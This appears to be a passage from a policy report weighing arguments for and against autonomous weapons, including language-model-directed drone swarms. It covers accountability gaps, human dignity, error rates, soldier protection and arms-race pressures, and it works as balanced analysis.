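| | Testing and outside limits cannot solve the problem | Evidence |
| No one answerable | Someone must be answerable for every wrongful killing | Moral judgement |
| | If software selects the target, sometimes no one is | Law and evidence |
| | Better rules and records cannot close this gap | Evidence |
| Human dignity | A person must make each decision to kill a human being | Moral judgement |
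| | Approving a mission in advance does not count as making that decision | Moral judgement |

The effects of small changes in wording are good evidence that language models are unpredictable in open-ended tasks. The government relied on this unpredictability in the Anthropic case. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of that kind, so changing suppliers would not remove the unpredictability.

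The claim that limits cannot help is weaker. In Ramos Silva and Burke's simulations, a separate program stopped every forbidden flight, whatever the model's output. People can also predict the harm from an attack in an empty stretch of sea without predicting the drone's path. The unpredictability argument is therefore much stronger against autonomous attacks in towns than against all autonomous weapons.

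Stanciuc's (2026) article on the Geneva talks is headlined *"You cannot hold a machine accountable"*, an argument the philosopher Robert Sparrow developed in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a drone selects a school bus by itself. The operator did not choose the bus, the commander did not expect the mistake, the programmers tried to prevent it, and punishing the software would be pointless.

The law covers part of this case. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, whether or not any individual is guilty. A commander who knowingly used the drones against civilians would be committing a crime, and one who ignored known faults might also face punishment. But war crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so a commander who honestly relied on good test results would probably not be guilty. Suppliers are less directly involved in the strike, and American law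 often protects those that built what the government specified.

The state may have to pay compensation even though no person is to blame. This can also happen when a human crew makes an honest mistake, so autonomy does not create this gap in responsibility, although it may widen it. An armed force can narrow the gap by having one person accept the error rate, the area and the lost-link rule in writing before each mission, provided that person understands the test results and has the authority to refuse.

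The argument from dignity holds that a machine should not select a human being to die, even if it never hits a civilian. Critics reply that an artillery shell does not consider its victims either, and that a frightened soldier may barely consider them. Supporters answer that a person chose where to fire the shell. No experiment can settle whether approving a drone's mission an hour before it strikes is a similar choice. The argument applies most clearly to weapons that target people, and hardly at all to a drone that shoots down other drones.

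### The case for regulated use

| Argument | Premise | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | Armed forces should choose the means that harm the fewest civilians | Moral judgement and existing law |
| | The system makes fewer wrongful strikes than people in the same conditions | Evidence |
| | It does not lead to so many more strikes that total harm rises | Evidence |
| Protection of soldiers | A state owes its soldiers protection from avoidable danger | Moral judgement |
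| | Autonomy protects them better than remote control | Evidence |
| | The gain justifies any extra risk to civilians | Evidence and moral judgement |
| An opponent's adoption | Opponents will use such weapons whatever others do | Evidence |
| | A side without them is likely to lose | Evidence |
| | A state may use them to avoid losing | Moral judgement |

The most serious argument against a total ban on autonomous weapons is that, if they made fewer mistakes than human crews, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Nobody has published a fair comparison showing that swarms directed by language models do make fewer mistakes, and a lower error rate alone would not guarantee fewer wrongful strikes. For example, human crews who carry out 100 strikes with a 3% error rate make three wrongful strikes, while a faster system that carries out 600 with a 1% error rate makes six. Testers can measure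 the error rate before the system is fielded, but only the armed force can limit the number of strikes.

Remotely controlled drones already protect soldiers by keeping their crews away from the target. Autonomy adds protection mainly if operators would otherwise have to work near the front, or if troops depend on an attack that jamming would stop. A commander can often get much of this benefit by letting software fly and search while a person approves the strike. When that is impossible, someone has to decide how much danger to shift from soldiers to civilians. They can use tests to estimate the harm to each group, but not to determine what trade-off would be fair.

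The argument that a military needs such drones because its opponents will use them is partly a forecast. It is a plausible one, since Ukraine already accuses Russia of using drones that choose their final targets. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for approval can look the same as one that does not, and the difference may be a single setting. Supporters of a ban can cite the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which outlawed them before they became common. But armies had alternatives to blinding lasers, and they may have no alternative to autonomous drones for attacking despite jamming.

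The argument from speed also relies on the premise that a side without such weapons would lose. In both arguments, this premise supports autonomous defences against other drones much better than it supports letting software choose which people to attack beside a village.
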